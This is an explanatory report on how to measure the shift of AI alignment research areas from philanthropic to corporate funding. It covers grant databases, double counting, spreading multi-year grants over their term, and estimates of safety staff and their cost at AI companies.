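# Measuring the shift of alignment research areas from philanthropic to corporate funding

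## What it means for a research area to move from philanthropic to corporate funding

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems act as their developers intend. A research area is a line of this work with shared methods or aims. For example, interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model computes internally, while researchers on dangerous-capability evaluation test whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon or could escape human control. Some areas began with foundation grants or as small research projects and later received money from AI companies and their investors. Measuring that shift means estimating how much each kind of funder spent on each area each year.

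Alignment research has four main kinds of funder. Foundations and individual donors give grants; the largest of them in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ their own alignment researchers. Venture investors buy shares in startups that do research or sell safety tools. Governments run institutes and fund universities.

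Alignment research already had a mix of philanthropic and corporate funding in 2023, when Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* listed funders for many of the research programmes then under way. Open Philanthropy paid for Redwood Research's work on AI control, which looks for ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms in a model during training, received $145,000 through Manifund, a platform for small grants. Anthropic's investors paid for its work on models that reason in plain English, and private investors backed a start-up selling an interpretability tool. The entries are rough, and several list the funder only as a question mark or "various".

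Grant-makers want to measure this shift mainly to avoid paying for research that companies will do anyway. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts three companies' safety papers by topic. It argues that funders who ignore companies' likely research may waste money duplicating it, and that they might do better to fund other work. Data on past spending only partly helps, because grant-makers need to know what companies will do in the future and what they would do if the grants stopped. To predict this, the paper considers whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

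Philanthropic funding can still be worthwhile in an area where companies spend heavily. Delaney and colleagues see value in government and philanthropic money for safety evaluations however much companies spend, because a company has a reason to write tests that its own models will pass, and a contractor hoping for repeat business has much the same reason. A large corporate presence in an area is therefore a reason for a grant-maker to reconsider its funding there, and in some areas it will have good reason to stay.

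### Who pays and who does the research

National statisticians have dealt with a larger version of this problem for decades. Their standard guide is the *Frascati Manual 2015*, the seventh edition of a text that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, first drew up with national experts in 1963. The manual distinguishes the source of funds, which is whoever pays for the research, from the performer, which is the organisation whose people do it.

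EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, but most of its named funders were companies. Gavin put its interpretability work at the equivalent of about 12 people working full time, plus some 50 part-time volunteers. The funders he named were Hugging Face, Stability AI, Lambda Labs, Canva, CoreWeave and the investor Nat Friedman. Sorting research by the legal form of the group that performs it would count this work as philanthropic.

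Counting research by who performs it instead of who funds it can reverse a conclusion. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the US government's agency for research statistics, American businesses performed research worth 0.93% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1953 but funded only 0.58%, while the federal government performed 0.29% and funded 0.71%. Business performed about 70% of American research that year, but the federal government funded more than half of it.

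The OECD sets out research spending in a grid, with a row for each funding sector and a column for each performing sector. Measuring corporate funding requires the whole business row, which covers all company money, wherever researchers spend it. Records on alignment research are not organized this way. A grant database covers part of the philanthropic row, and a count of safety staff at AI companies covers the business column. Adding the two counts a foundation's grant to a company twice and misses a company's gift to a university.

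To fill in the grid, OECD strongly recommends asking the performer, who is best placed to know whether the money went on research, how much there was, where it came from and in which year the work took place. Official surveys do not single out alignment research, so outside estimators have to rely on what funders and employers publish. Two of the manual's rules still apply. Grant money counts in the year researchers spend it, not the year it was awarded. An organisation that regrants money, meaning it passes the money on to another organisation, leaves it out of its own total so that only the final performer reports it.

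### The corporate share

For research area *a* in year *t*, let C stand for what companies and their investors spend, P for philanthropic spending and G for government spending. The corporate share is then

S(a, t) = C(a, t) / (C(a, t) + P(a, t) + G(a, t))

Any further payer, such as a university drawing on its own funds, adds a term to the denominator.

Venture capital belongs in C. The OECD classes money that a firm raises from investors as internal funds, along with retained profits and bank loans, so research at a venture-backed start-up is business-funded. Only what the start-up spends on the area that year counts. If a company raises $50 million and spends $6 million of it on interpretability this year, it adds $6 million to C.

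The formula also needs budgets split by area, which organisations seldom publish. Gavin lists Redwood's entire budget for the previous year, $5.3 million, under two separate research programmes. Both entries are labelled "whole org", but anyone who added up the column without reading the labels would count Redwood's money twice.

Government funding needs its own term because omitting it inflates the corporate share, and combining it with philanthropy can hide changes in foundation spending. Suppose companies spend $40 million on an area, while foundations and a government institute spend $10 million each. The corporate share is 67%, but it rises to 80% if the estimator leaves out the institute. This omission is easy to make. Gavin's figure of roughly $20 million for capability evaluations in 2023, for example, expressly excluded "the new government efforts". Adding government to philanthropy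 gives the correct corporate share, but if foundations cut their spending from $10 million to $2 million while a government institute goes from nothing to $8 million, the combined figure stays at $10 million.

A list of government laboratories is not enough to identify government-funded research, because much of that research happens elsewhere. In 2023 the US federal government funded $142 billion of research in constant 2017 dollars, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Its own laboratories and research centres performed $61 billion of this, universities $44 billion and businesses $27 billion. Universities also have many funders. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures* puts American university research at $117.7 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, with $64.7 billion from the federal government, $6.4 billion from business and $6.7 billion from non-profit organisations.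 Although these totals cover every field, and alignment groups may well rely more on foundations than the average laboratory does, a university affiliation is still weak evidence of who funded a paper.

OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), the manual's chapter on public money, describes a quicker way to measure G, which is to go through government budgets and estimate how much of each item is research. Budget figures come out sooner than survey returns, and they link the money to a policy aim. But a large sum may go to an agency that hands out grants, and the main budget will not necessarily show which laboratories received them.

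Even when every term is defined, a funding share can mislead without the dollar amounts. In a hypothetical area with no government money, philanthropists spend $10 million every year while company spending grows from $2 million to $40 million a year. The corporate share rises from 17% (2 out of 12) to 80% (40 out of 50). A report that philanthropy's share had fallen from 83% to 20% would be accurate, but most readers would think philanthropists were retreating, when their spending had stayed the same and total funding had roughly quadrupled.

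American research as a whole has followed this pattern. Federal research funding rose sevenfold in constant dollars, from $20.7 billion in 1953 to an estimated $148 billion in 2024, according to NCSES. Over the same period, the federal share of all American research funding fell from about 54% to about 19%, because business funding grew much faster.

### Four events that raise the corporate share

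At least four different events can raise the share, and they have different consequences for a grant-maker. The table shows the pattern each would produce on its own.

| Event | Philanthropic spending | Corporate spending | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists withdraw | Falls | Steady | Grants to the area shrink in dollars, and non-profits cut posts without their staff turning up at companies |
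| Companies add money | Steady | Rises | Companies open posts or projects that are new to the area, and non-profits keep their people |
| Researchers change employer | Falls if non-profits leave the posts empty | Rises | The same names appear on non-profit staff lists one year and company lists the next |
| Existing work takes a new label | Steady | Rises on paper | The same team did the same work a year earlier under another name |

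Withdrawal shows up as a fall in dollar amounts. In the NCSES figures, for example, US federal research funding fell from $110 billion in 1987 to $92 billion in 2000, after adjustment for inflation. In a field as small as alignment, though, the timing of a few large grants can make funders seem to withdraw when they haven't. If a foundation awards $9 million for three years of work and an estimator counts all of it in the first year, philanthropic spending seems to collapse in the second. The same grant is a steady $3 million a year if the estimator spreads it over the years in which researchers spend it.

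When companies add to philanthropic funding rather than replace it, philanthropic funding holds steady or grows. Business-funded research in the United States rose from 1.81% of GDP in 2014 to 2.54% in 2024, according to NCSES, while federal funding grew in real terms from $123 billion to $148 billion. In a single alignment area, evidence of added funding would be new company research done by people who were not already working on the subject elsewhere.

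Moves between employers are harder to detect from money alone, because the same researcher may cost a company more than a non-profit. Suppose ten researchers leave a non-profit where each cost $300,000 a year, including benefits, overheads and computing, and join a company where each costs $1 million. If the non-profit does not replace them, philanthropic spending falls by $3 million and corporate spending rises by $10 million. Total spending on the area rises by $7 million, but counting FTEs as well as dollars shows that the number of researchers has not changed. If the non-profit hires replacements at the old cost, the dollar figures are the same as if the company had recruited ten newcomers. The area gains ten researchers in both cases, so only a comparison of names can show whether the company hired from the non-profit.

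Relabelling can be the largest source of error, because company research on AI is much bigger than alignment research. Gavin complained in 2023 that "motivated semantic creep" had already forced researchers to half-abandon the term "AI safety". In his own review, he estimated that about 1,000 FTEs, funded by large technology companies and venture capitalists, worked on adjusting models' outputs through human feedback and similar training, compared with perhaps 80 on reconstructing in detail what models compute. The corporate share of the field as a whole will largely depend on whether dual-purpose work like human feedback training, which makes a system both safer and easier to sell, counts as alignment.

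Changes in what gets labeled as research also affect official statistics. In the American business survey for 2023, some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of research and development. The national total was meaningfully lower than earlier returns had implied, and NCSES warns that the change affects comparisons with earlier years. The total could have dropped without any change in the companies' research. Researchers can check for this problem in an alignment area by recounting every year under one definition. If the rise in corporate spending disappears, it was a result of relabeling.

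Cases will usually mix these events, so the order in which an estimator checks for them matters. It is best to fix the definition of the area first, then match researchers' names across employers, and only then check the dollar figures for withdrawn or new funding. An estimator who starts with the dollar figures is likely to credit a company with new research when it has only renamed a team or hired one from a non-profit.

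## Philanthropic grant databases

Philanthropic spending is the best-documented input to the corporate share calculation, because most large funders of alignment research publish lists of their grants. But these lists record awards, which recipients may spend over several years and on several kinds of work. To estimate yearly spending on one research area, a researcher must collect the grants, remove double-counted money, spread multi-year grants over their duration, assign each grant to an area, and decide how to treat general-support grants.

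### What the public records contain

Coefficient Giving has the largest database. A typical entry gives the focus area, recipient, amount and month of the award. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the database covers the "vast majority" of its grants, and most entries appear within a few months of the award. Coefficient leaves out a few grants whose publication could put recipients at risk, and it combines some similar grants into one entry. From 2012 to mid-2025, it also wrote a short summary page for most grants, so estimators have less text to work with for later grants, which are also much larger.

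The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, mainly on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn. Its 2025 round had twelve evaluators in three tracks, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, has a copy of SFF's list, with columns for the round, the source of the money, the organisation, the amount, the charity that receives the payment and the purpose. The organisation and the charity can differ, as with a $79,000 grant for a project of the Agent Foundations Field Network that goes to a charity called Ashgro. Some amounts also include matching pledges, which depend on other donors giving and may never be paid. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Palisade Research* shows a total of $1.1 million for that AI safety group, made up of an ordinary grant of $10,000 and a matching pledge of $1,123,000.

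The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made much smaller grants than Open Philanthropy, many of them to individuals. Stephen McAleese, who has compiled yearly AI safety totals from these databases, found a median grant of about $25,000 at the LTFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, lists each grant's fund, project summary, grantee and payout. Its fund managers also used to write reports explaining their decisions, but these took a lot of time. Manifund's project pages can include the applicant's own account of the work and a public comment thread, though Manifund moved only about $6 million in 2025.

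The FTX Future Fund made grants for a few months in 2022, until its funder, the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt. That June, it published its grants on two web pages, which are still available on the Internet Archive. ben.smith (2022), in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, found the archived lists shorter than he expected and asked whether they were complete. They can be checked against the fund's reported total of $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, given in a press article that Longterm Wiki preserves. Even a complete list would overstate what recipients kept, because many had to return money they received after 11 August. McAleese therefore stopped counting at the start of August, and estimated that the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety by then.

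US foundations and charities also file tax returns, on Forms 990-PF and 990, which can reveal grants that a funder never announced. But the *Grants data fact sheet* from Candid, a non-profit that compiles such data, says that a year's records tend to be complete about two years after the year ends. Complete data for 2025 should therefore arrive around the end of 2027. In March 2026, the newest public tax data for OpenAI's foundation covered 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation gave away about $7.6 million that year, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research. Individuals who give directly do not file a public list of their gifts.

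Searching a grant database by focus area or recipient will miss some relevant grants. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy gave about $1 million to ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for technical alignment jobs. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* shows that the funder filed this grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a filter on its AI focus area would miss it. Open Philanthropy also paid $1,126,160 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for computing that the Center for Human-Compatible AI would use, and a search for grants to the centre would miss this one.

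Combined databases save effort but add errors. *EA Grants Database* uses a script to gather the published grants of several of these funders. Early users noticed that the smallest entries looked like mistakes in reading the source data, and that several months of Coefficient's grants were missing. The developer fixed both problems, but users could easily have mistaken the missing autumn grants for a drop in funding.

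### Removing money that appears twice

The same award can appear in two funders' records. Open Philanthropy recommended many grants that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, paid for. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a $12 million award that is also listed on Open Philanthropy's site, so anyone who merges the two databases without matching entries will count it as $24 million. Recipients' announcements can also lead to double counting. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), most of it from a single award already in Coefficient's records.

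Regranting needs more care, because the grant to a regranter and the regranter's own grants are both real payments, and adding them can count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) money in 2022, according to McAleese. In 2023 it gave the LTFF $3.1 million, and the LTFF made $6.67 million of grants, about two thirds of them for AI safety. Adding the two figures gives $9.77 million, but the LTFF's grantees received only $6.67 million.

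Matching funds can add to the double counting across databases. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant to the LTFF with an offer of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million, and EA Funds reported in December that donors had used the whole offer. Some of the donations came through Manifund. On Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page, a fund manager later wrote that the LTFF had paid out both the Manifund donations and the matching money. If someone gave $1 through Manifund and Open Philanthropy added $2, the LTFF could pay $3 to a researcher. Manifund's database would list $1, Open Philanthropy's $2 and the LTFF's $3, for a total of $6 when the researcher received only $3.

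The simplest correction is to delete every grant made to another grant-maker and keep the grants which that grant-maker goes on to make, because their project descriptions help with assigning a research area. Deleting entries is safer than subtracting a lump sum from the total. If Open Philanthropy filed its payment to the LTFF outside its AI focus area, the payment may never have entered the data, in which case subtracting it would make the total too low.

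Funders use the word "regrant" differently, so an estimator should check who made a payment before deleting it as a regrant. The copied records in *FTX grants* describe a $5 million payment to the research group Ought as a regrant, but they list the FTX fund as the payer and Ought as the direct recipient, so the payment should stay in the count.

The LTFF's closure in 2026 creates another chain. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the managers will distribute up to three quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new shared grant process in which Tallinn and Moskovitz also take part. The rest will seed EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund. A 2024 donation to the LTFF could therefore appear in a new fund's grant list in 2027 and look like new philanthropy.

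### Spreading grants over their term

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It received a five-year grant of $5,555,550 in August 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, and a second five-year grant in January 2021. Open Philanthropy now lists the second grant at $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year. The table compares counting each grant in full in the year it was awarded with spreading it evenly over the months of its term.

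| Year | Booked at award | Spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.6 million | $0.5 million |
| 2017 to 2020, each year | $0 | $1.1 million |
| 2021 | $12.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 2022 to 2025, each year | $0 | $2.4 million |

Booking the grants at award suggests that Open Philanthropy abandoned CHAI twice. Spread out, the same records show that its support roughly doubled.

Spreading a grant over several years requires guessing when the spending begins. The 2021 figure includes seven months of the old grant and a full year of the new one. If CHAI used up the first grant before starting on the second, the 2021 figure would be $1.6 million instead of $3.0 million, and the new money would last until mid-2026. Actual spending is also uneven, particularly at a new organisation that still has to hire. For an independent non-profit, an estimator can compare the result with the total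 expenses on its tax return, but a university's return does not list one centre's expenses separately.

An estimator who wants a figure for 2020 has to collect grants going back to 2016 or earlier, because CHAI was still spending its 2016 grant in 2020. Estimators should also note the date they downloaded the data, because recorded totals for past years can change. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy changed the amount of CHAI's second grant but kept the award date of January 2021, which altered the recorded total for 2021.

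These choices matter more as grants get larger. Resolution is a non-profit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that it started in June 2026 and announced its first funding in July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the award into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for regranting. The announcement does not specify the period the grant covers.

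Suppose, for illustration, that companies spend $30 million a year on Resolution's area, other philanthropists spend $10 million, and governments spend nothing. The next table shows the corporate share under four ways of counting the award. The versions that spread the award over time assume that spending starts in July 2026 and lasts three years.

| Treatment of the Resolution grant | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
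|---|---|---|---|
| All $160 million booked in 2026 | 75% | 15% | 75% |
| $108 million base booked in 2026 | 75% | 20% | 75% |
| $108 million base spread over three years | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| All $160 million spread over three years | 75% | 45% | 32% |

Between 2026 and 2027, the corporate share jumps if the estimator counts the whole grant in the year it is awarded and falls if the estimator spreads it over the grant's term, even though companies behave the same way in every row. Leaving out the conditional money barely affects the direction of the trend, but it changes the corporate share by several percentage points. A cautious estimate includes only the base grant until Resolution reports that it has met the conditions for the rest.

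### Assigning grants to research areas

Few grants specify a research area, because funders often choose a team and let it decide what to work on. Many SFF entries give the purpose as general support of the organisation. Large grants with a stated purpose can be just as hard to assign to a research area. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists an award of $28,675,000 over three years, or about $9.6 million a year. The award covers a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs, but the entry gives no breakdown of the amounts.

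Small grants can be hard to classify too. In a payout report, the Long-Term Future Fund described a $40,680 grant towards a Stanford student's master's degree. The student planned technical work that would help with AI governance, so a reader could reasonably file the grant under technical research, governance or training.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) took the grants in Open Philanthropy's AI focus area, removed those for policy and sorted the rest by research area, usually from the grant's name alone. It found $28 million in technical grants in 2024 up to the time of writing, with 68% for evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding evaluations, funding fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024, a drop of 83% over two years.

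These figures appear to show the funder withdrawing from other kinds of technical research, but they may overstate the fall. The author counted each grant in full in the year it was awarded, so multi-year grants from 2022 could account for part of the fall. The 2024 figure was projected from part of a year, and the database may not yet have included the latest grants. The author also acknowledged that there were "definitely errors" in the labels. The shift towards evaluations is more credible than the size of the fall, because most of the evaluation grants came from a single open call for proposals on benchmarks and are therefore relatively easy to identify.

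Labelling errors do not cancel out when a few grants account for most of the money. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant at $1.67 million, more than six times the median. If a database held 99 grants of $250,000 and one of $20 million, a reader who mislabelled only the largest would label 99% of the grants correctly but misclassify 45% of the money. Researchers should therefore report accuracy as a share of dollars and check the largest grants by hand.

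Errors also move money from large areas into small ones. Let T(a) be the true funding of area *a*, and let m(a, b) be the fraction of that money which the reader assigns to area *b*. The recorded funding of area *b* is then

R(b) = Σ m(a, b) × T(a), summed over every area *a*

Suppose evaluations receive $19 million and interpretability $2 million, and a reader classifies every interpretability grant correctly but files a tenth of the evaluation money under interpretability. Recorded interpretability funding would be $3.9 million, nearly double the actual amount. If evaluations had received only $5 million the year before, and interpretability the same $2 million, the same error rate would have put recorded interpretability funding at $2.5 million. Recorded funding would then have grown by more than 50% while actual funding stayed the same.

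A language model can label thousands of grants cheaply under one fixed set of instructions, and the labelling is easy to repeat with a different definition. But it cannot recover information missing from an entry, and may instead rely on what the organisation is best known for. For example, Redwood Research is now known for AI control, so a model may label its earliest grants as control even though they predate that work. People who know the field can make the same mistake, but a model's errors are likely to be more consistent, so getting the same answer from it twice is weak evidence that the answer is right. A better check is to have two people independently label a sample, using each organisation's papers and staff pages from the year of the grant, and compare the model's labels with theirs.

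General support grants need a separate rule. If an organisation works in only one area, the whole grant can be assigned to that area. If it works in several, the estimator can divide the grant by the number of researchers in each area, provided that staff lists for that year exist. Otherwise it is more honest to leave the money unassigned and report a range. For example, if an area receives $6 million in grants that clearly belong to it and up to $10 million more in general support, and companies spend $20 million on it, the corporate share is between 56% and 77%. Reporting a single figure, such as 65%, would hide how much the result depends on the unassigned money.

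### Totals for 2024 to 2026

McAleese's series covers AI safety as a whole, so he doesn't have to divide funding by research area, but he still has to decide what counts as safety. He estimated that in 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million and SFF about $30 million. His table for 2024, updated in January 2025, follows.

| Source | AI safety funding in 2024 | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million | |
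| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | Out of $19.86 million for all causes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0 million | Out of $5.4 million for all causes |
| National Science Foundation, safe-learning programme | $10.0 million | US government |
| AI Safety Fund | $3.0 million | Set up by an industry body |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million | Paid for by OpenAI |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0 million | Estimated from announced programmes |
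| Manifund | $1.5 million | |
| Other | $1.0 million | |
| **Total** | **$111.2 million** | |

The total includes the government programme and the two company-backed funds, which need separate treatment from philanthropy. Without them, it is $88.3 million, and Open Philanthropy's share rises from 57% to 72%. Some double counting may also remain, because Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the National Science Foundation programme over two years and also supported the LTFF.

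Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million in 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations), far more than McAleese's figure for that year. The three figures for this funder in 2024 are therefore $28 million, $63.6 million and $168 million. The lowest covers only technical grants over part of the year. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from fieldbuilding grants filed outside the AI focus area and from grants that Coefficient had not yet published, but the totals alone do not show how much each contributed. Funding appears to grow more than fivefold from 2024 to 2025 if McAleese's figure is used for 2024 and Coefficient's for 2025, but it doubles if Coefficient's figures are used for both years.

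Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The 2025 total depends on which grants are counted. Public entries for that year in two of its funds, one for AI and one for wider catastrophic risks, add up to about $400 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each of the 89 recipients one or two causes based on their websites, and found that 86% of the money, or about $30 million, went to AI. McAleese's figures imply only 66% for 2024, but different people decided what counted as AI, so the difference is weak evidence that SFF's priorities changed. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors,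 directed more than $60 million in 2025, according to a staff member. Adding Coefficient's $351 million and SFF's $30 million gives about $440 million for 2025, without removing any overlap or counting smaller funders. Funding may grow much further if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. In that case, Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

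The totals for 2026 are commitments, and recipients will spend much of the money later. Besides Resolution's $160 million, Coefficient Giving describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. The three awards total about $298 million, or about $94 million a year over their terms, again assuming that Resolution's base funding lasts three years and excluding its conditional money. Philanthropic spending on AI safety is therefore rising more slowly than commitments, and it could keep rising in 2027 even if Coefficient makes fewer new awards.

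## Safety staff at AI companies, and what they cost

AI companies publish no equivalent of a grant database for the safety research they do themselves. Estimators therefore count the people who do it and multiply by a cost per person:

Yearly cost = N × w × m

Here N is the number of safety staff in full-time equivalents, w is their average salary, and m is a multiplier for benefits, offices, computing and the employer's other costs. The full cost per researcher is w × m.

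McAleese applied this method in 2023 to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a London start-up. He estimated that running their safety teams as non-profits would cost $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied salaries by about two to get total costs, so the central figure implies roughly $16 million in salaries, enough for 80 people at $200,000 or 40 at $400,000. He thought the estimate was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI would spend far more on computing than a non-profit does.

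His table for 2024 totals $111.2 million and leaves out these in-house teams. The only company money in it is $12.9 million from two grant funds, about 12% of the total. Adding $32 million for staff raises the corporate share to 31%, though the staff figure is a year older than the rest of the table.

### The multiplier

Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to the cost of a salary, according to McAleese. To estimate the remaining costs, he compared total expenses with wages on the tax returns of two non-profits. Expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. He settled on a multiple of two as a rule of thumb.

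The choice of ratio makes a large difference. A hundred people with an average salary of $400,000 earn $40 million a year in total. They cost $64 million a year with MIRI's ratio and $132 million with Redwood's. If foundations and governments spend $60 million a year on the same area, the corporate share is 52% with MIRI's ratio and 69% with Redwood's.

The gap between the two non-profits is probably due in part to the kind of research they do. MIRI was known for mathematical theory, which needs little computing, while Redwood runs experiments on language models. We can't tell from two tax returns how much of the difference is computing and how much is office space or events. Still, using the same multiplier for every research area will probably overstate spending on theory and understate spending on experiments.

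Non-profits are also a poor guide to pay because they cannot give their staff shares. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1 trillion at the top of the price range for its November 2026 stock-market listing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the value at about $1.4 trillion after including employees' stock options, restricted shares and stock set aside to match charitable donations. An estimate based on salaries alone may leave out a large part of a researcher's pay.

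Multiplying shares by m would be a mistake too, because rent and health insurance don't rise with the value of someone's stock. Suppose a researcher receives $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares each year. If m is 2, multiplying the whole package gives $2 million, while multiplying only the salary and then adding the shares gives $1.4 million, which is closer to what the company pays.

### How estimators count the staff

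Safety researchers are harder to count at large AI companies than at small non-profits, where a team page may list nearly everyone. The companies decline to give numbers, and safety researchers are a small part of their workforce, so estimators have to piece together a count from several kinds of public record.

LinkedIn profiles include people who never publish, and their employment dates help reconstruct staffing in earlier years. But many researchers at AI companies have the title "member of technical staff", which covers both safety and product work. Author lists are better evidence of what someone works on, but they miss unpublished research and don't show how long each author spent on a paper.

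An estimator can take names from papers, check each person's employer and dates on LinkedIn, and count part-time contributors as fractions. If 30 people at a company have published on AI control, and 12 of them spend about half their time on it while the other 18 work on it full time, the company has about 24 FTEs in that area. The fractions are guesses unless someone asks the researchers.

Job advertisements can show where a company plans to expand, and often what it will pay. But a company may never fill the post, and the word "safety" in an advertisement doesn't always mean research, so a keyword search would also count communications jobs. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes several OpenAI openings for jobs explaining its safety work to the public. One was for a "strategic narrative and impact lead", whose duties included producing retrospectives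 on the impact of safety work. Anthropic advertised for a head of marketing narrative who would tell businesses about the potential of "safe AI".

Reorganisations can break a time series even when nobody changes jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Anyone who had been counting the members of a safety team would now have to count either a much larger department or nobody. Tracking named people and their work avoids this problem.

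### Counts from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, McAleese listed 70 organisations that did technical AI safety research and estimated the number of people at each. His total was about 620 active FTEs, compared with about 300 in his 2022 estimate. He estimated 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together 14% of the total.

McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites himself. He chose each number by intuition after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Readers found one non-profit listed twice, and another version of the dataset has 604 active FTEs. Errors of that size matter less than the list's omissions.

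One critic argued that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out anyone doing the same work at a university or in a company team with another name. The critic acknowledged that some staff at safety organisations do other things, but expected the count to omit more people than it wrongly included. McAleese agreed that he was using these organisations' headcount as a proxy for the size of the field. He said it would miss, for example, a language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

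Estimates of the corporate share are probably too low, because estimators are more likely to miss safety researchers at companies, where they are scattered among thousands of colleagues. A non-profit devoted to safety is easy to find, and an estimator can count most of its staff.

Other readers were surprised by how low the company figures were, and one believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, partly from the companies' research agendas and papers. He accepted that he could be underestimating the numbers at companies that had grown quickly or had many people working on safety some of the time.

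The dataset is also much weaker for earlier years. McAleese's growth charts assume that each organisation has had its 2025 headcount since it was founded. They therefore show Anthropic with 40 safety researchers in 2021, its first year, and Google DeepMind with 30 in 2010. His 2022 model assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily. That method would give Anthropic about 20 in 2023, half the newer figure. Both figures come from assumptions about growth, so the charts cannot show when companies expanded their safety research.

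A larger count appeared in March 2026 in Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* After AI companies declined to give her staff numbers, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people working full-time on safety, including 119 at Anthropic, among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

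That is three times McAleese's figure for Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of growth. Glass.ai used a much broader definition, which included security and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also searched among safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that all its key teams work on safety, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Anthropic may well be right, but 119 could still be too high for alignment research alone. The count also depends on whether people who do post-training are included as safety staff.

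The table shows what these headcounts would cost at an illustrative salary of $400,000, with no allowance for shares.

| Headcount | People | Multiplier 1.6 | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, McAleese 2025 | 40 | $26 million | $32 million | $53 million |
| Anthropic, Glass.ai 2026 | 119 | $76 million | $95 million | $157 million |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, McAleese 2025 | 85 | $54 million | $68 million | $112 million |
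| The same three and xAI, Glass.ai 2026 | 373 | $239 million | $298 million | $492 million |

For Anthropic alone, the highest figure is six times the lowest. If other funders spent $100 million on the same work, the corporate share would be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

Neither count divides a company's staff among research areas. McAleese assigns each organisation a single category and counts all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability. To measure one area, an estimator has to work from the names of individual staff.

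### What company accounts disclose

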